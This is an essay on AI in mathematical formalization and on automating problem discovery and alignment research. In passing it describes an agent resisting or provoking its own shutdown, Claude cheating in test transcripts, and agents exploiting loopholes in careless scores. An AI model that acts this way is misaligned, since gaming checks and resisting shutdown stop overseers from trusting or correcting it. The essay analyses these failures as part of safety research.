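Mathematicians can translate a proof into a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. AI systems now do much of this translation. Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the Lean code for a 2026 paper in which Georg Pichler proved three conjectures about noisy communication. Tian and Narayanan (2026) include that paper in *From Formulation to Articulation*, which classifies 24 recent results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. Lean had checked the whole argument for seven of them.

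AI systems can also find the proofs. Suppose someone sends a long string of random bits down a line that flips each bit with a fixed probability, and you record one yes-or-no fact about the original string. The Courtade–Kumar conjecture is that no such fact shares more information with the received string than the value of a single original bit does. Three groups published proofs in September 2026, all with AI help, and OpenAI's collection of AI-produced mathematics contains a fourth. Lean has checked three of the four.

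Something similar happened with a 2004 conjecture that combining messages inside a network of two-way links never beats sending each along its own route. It stood until October 2026, when two groups, both using GPT-6 models, published different counterexamples. The new models are probably why both results came in the same month. Once a problem is stated exactly and everyone has access to the same models, the first group to solve it may be only days or weeks ahead of the next.

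Neither task requires choosing a definition. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given, but not that those definitions match what somebody meant. Tian and Narayanan point out that checking this match can be difficult. In one of their cases, Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos wrote the theorem statements in Lean themselves and had OpenAI's Codex write the formal proofs, so people still decided what the statements meant. They also started from an exact inequality, which made their job much easier than turning a worry about AI into mathematics.

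Suppose that, in the shutdown problem, Soares and colleagues had required only that the agent obey the button and have no incentive to block it. An AI system could then have proved in Lean that a very large reward for shutting down is a solution. The proof would be correct, but nothing in it would show that the requirements lacked a rule against provoking a shutdown.

There is no known case of an AI system turning an informal safety worry into a definition that researchers then adopted. AI systems have helped with smaller choices. Vincent Tan, for example, reports that AI helped him formulate and refine intermediate lemmas for two papers on noisy channels, but he had already chosen the problem.

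### Who chose the question?

To show such differences, Tian and Narayanan grade each result by where its decisive question came from. They introduced the grades for mathematics, but the shutdown problem can illustrate them.

| Grade | What the person supplies | What the AI system supplies | How the shutdown problem might have arisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-0, human-formulated | An exact problem | A solution | A person lists the five requirements and asks for an agent that meets them. |
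| F-1, AI-refined | A field, a broad aim or a first question | A reformulation or subproblem that changes the direction of the research | A person asks how to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. The system points out that it might also provoke one. |
| F-2, AI-originated | Only broad guidance about the field | The question, with an account of why it is new and important | A person asks for neglected problems in AI safety. The system proposes the shutdown problem. |

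The highest grade requires substantial evidence of what the person first asked and what happened afterwards. The system must also have explained why the question was new and significant before anyone selected it for further work. Restating a person's problem, proposing a close variant or adding a motivation later doesn't count.

All 24 results in the survey received the lowest grade. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of the results settle named conjectures, which people had already formulated. The cases are also illustrative rather than representative, and authors may be reluctant to admit that an AI system thought of their question.

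In one respect, a machine's discoveries would be easier to study than a person's. We can't test whether Soares and colleagues, starting again in 2014, would write the same list. But if developers keep the model and the original prompt, they can run it a hundred times and count how often it raises the same problem. They can also give the prompt to other companies' models to see whether those would have found it.

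### Systems that look for problems

Some researchers have built systems specifically to find questions. Gharat and Komiyama (2026), in *SGHA*, describe one that looks for problems implied by several papers together but not stated in any of them. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts short claims from the papers, such as that a method assumes one thing or fails under another.
2. It links them in a graph and searches for suggestive patterns, such as a method that relies on an assumption and a nearby setting where that assumption fails.
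3. Several AI roles look for supporting evidence, counterevidence and practical obstacles, and a fixed rule rejects the weak candidates.
4. It writes the surviving gaps up as problems, with assumptions, objectives and criteria for success.

In one example, the system found that researchers had assumed rewards follow a linear rule when analysing an algorithm for choosing among uncertain options. Related work described nonlinear cases that would require approximation, so the system proposed studying when the algorithm fails in those cases. Gharat and Komiyama selected 1,250 papers from five areas of machine learning and ended up with 39 verified gaps, which the system grouped into 15 families of problems.

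Five AI models then compared the results with those of an earlier idea-generating system, AI Scientist-v2, without knowing which system wrote which. On average, they scored SGHA higher on how well-posed the problems were, how easily someone could formalize them, and every other criterion except how narrow the proposals were. So a small model can write a clear problem statement from published evidence, which covers some of the work of formalization. But the judges assessed only how well the problems were formulated, which can't show whether anyone needed the problem or would have missed it without the system.

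A harder test would be to give such a system only papers from before 2015 and see whether it proposed anything like the five requirements for corrigibility. The underlying model's training data would also have to end before 2015, or the system might reproduce the requirements from that data.

Searching the literature probably works better for some discoveries than others. King (2026) recalls in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that in 1986 Don Swanson linked separate studies of fish oil and of Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, which no publication had connected directly. The debate proposal and the superposition model also borrowed from other fields, and an AI system can read across far more fields than a person can. The literature would have been less help in noticing the danger of an agent that provokes its own shutdown, if nobody had yet described anything like it.

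Other proposals have even less evidence behind them. In *Towards AI Agents Supported Research Problem Formulation*, Pereira, Mendez and Baldassarre (2025) imagine agents that help software researchers draft a problem and simulate how managers and engineers would rate it. They offer an invented scenario and say the idea still needs empirical testing.

### The case for leaving problems to people

In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) argue that people should keep the job of finding problems, at least for now. They draw on Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and an agreed test of success, and ill-structured ones, which have to be formulated before anyone can try to solve them. AI systems are increasingly good at well-structured problems, but experienced researchers report that the systems often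 fail to recognize when an observation doesn't fit existing theories. King, who is much more optimistic about automating science, also thinks people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. He considers it an unsolved problem how a machine could invent concepts its designers did not specify.

Ting and colleagues warn that scientists who leave all problem-solving to AI may lose the expertise they need to find problems. Barnes and Christiano, for instance, might not have learned how common obfuscated arguments were if they had only read a summary of an agent's results. Cheap AI labour could also draw researchers towards the questions it makes easy, even if others matter more.

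Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "taste", the sense of which ideas are promising. If experiments take few resources, agents can try many directions that an expert would have dismissed. This worked for weak-to-strong supervision because every attempt received a score. Possible safety problems come with no such score, so someone who generates ten thousand of them still needs taste to decide which to pursue.

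Adding more searchers also helps less when they are alike. Wen and colleagues found that agents with no assigned direction soon settled on a few approaches. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point prevented this and led to better results. People also converge on the same approaches, as ARC's contest showed. But copies of one model share all their training, so a thousand of them may overlook the same thing.

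### Work that no test can grade

To rely on AI for the less structured parts of alignment research, people need to be able to tell whether it has done them well. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that this is easiest where experiments or formal methods can expose mistakes. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research, and suggests first doing a lot of the checkable work, then using it to help automate the conceptual work safely. The experiments at Anthropic fit the first step of this plan.

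One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work more than Carlsmith allowed. The reader had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release and found very different numbers. More measurements won't help someone choose between such figures until they have worked out what each one measures. Benchmarks have the same problem. Palisade and DeepMind, for example, counted compliance differently.

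Checking that a system has missed nothing is harder still. An expert can examine a problem that an AI system reports, but nobody has a complete list of undiscovered problems to test the system against. A reader in the same debate asked how anyone could verify that an AI trained to produce conceptual insights was not missing things all the time. A system whose reports were all sound could therefore appear excellent at discovery and still overlook the most important danger.

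*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concludes that automating alignment research with AI agents could lead developers to release a dangerous system, even if no agent tries to deceive them. Many alignment research tasks have no clear criteria, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed, so the agents' work would contain errors that nobody notices. People could also draw overconfident conclusions from individually correct results.

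Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of overlooking a certain flaw. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is about one in ten million. If copies of one model ran all ten and share a blind spot, that chance could be close to 20 percent, and a reader who treated ten favourable results as independent would be far too confident.

Research on making AI more capable may suffer less from this. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* gives two possible reasons: nobody can safely test alignment methods on a superintelligent system, and alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs than capabilities research does. Others add that companies can eventually judge capabilities by revenue, and can usually try again after a failed attempt. Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may well be easier to automate. Companies also have strong reasons to try. Mowshowitz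 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the company's business plan.

### How cheap labour changes the ranking

Cheap AI labour makes ordinary software, first versions of tests and proofs of stated theorems easier to replace, and it also changes the waits between steps. If AI cuts the average wait for a shared test or tool from two years to two months but leaves the four-year wait for a precise statement of the problem unchanged, the wait for the statement rises from 67 to 96 percent of the total.

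Defining a problem well also becomes more important, because agents can start work on it the same day. Nine agents will find the loopholes in a careless score faster than two people would, and may produce an impressive result that solves the wrong problem.

AI systems make only part of discovery easier to replace. Once people know what a failure looks like, AI systems can search for it on a larger scale than anyone could before. After the first experiment had shown how Claude cheats, Anthropic had a model look for cheating in about 1,600 transcripts from the second, and it flagged attempts in 39. Noticing a kind of failure that nobody has described, or seeing that the usual definition leaves something out, is probably now the contribution least likely to come from someone else.

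Well-documented cases of AI systems being the first to identify a safety problem would weaken this conclusion, especially if outside researchers confirmed the problems and several companies' models found them on repeated runs. A reliable way to judge conceptual work would also weaken it. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods could train agents on tasks that are hard to grade, such as planning a research project.

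Infrastructure could also become the hardest contribution to replace if access and computing power stay scarce while labour becomes cheap. Only Anthropic could set Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. An outside researcher with a better idea and a thousand agents would still have had no such model to test it on.
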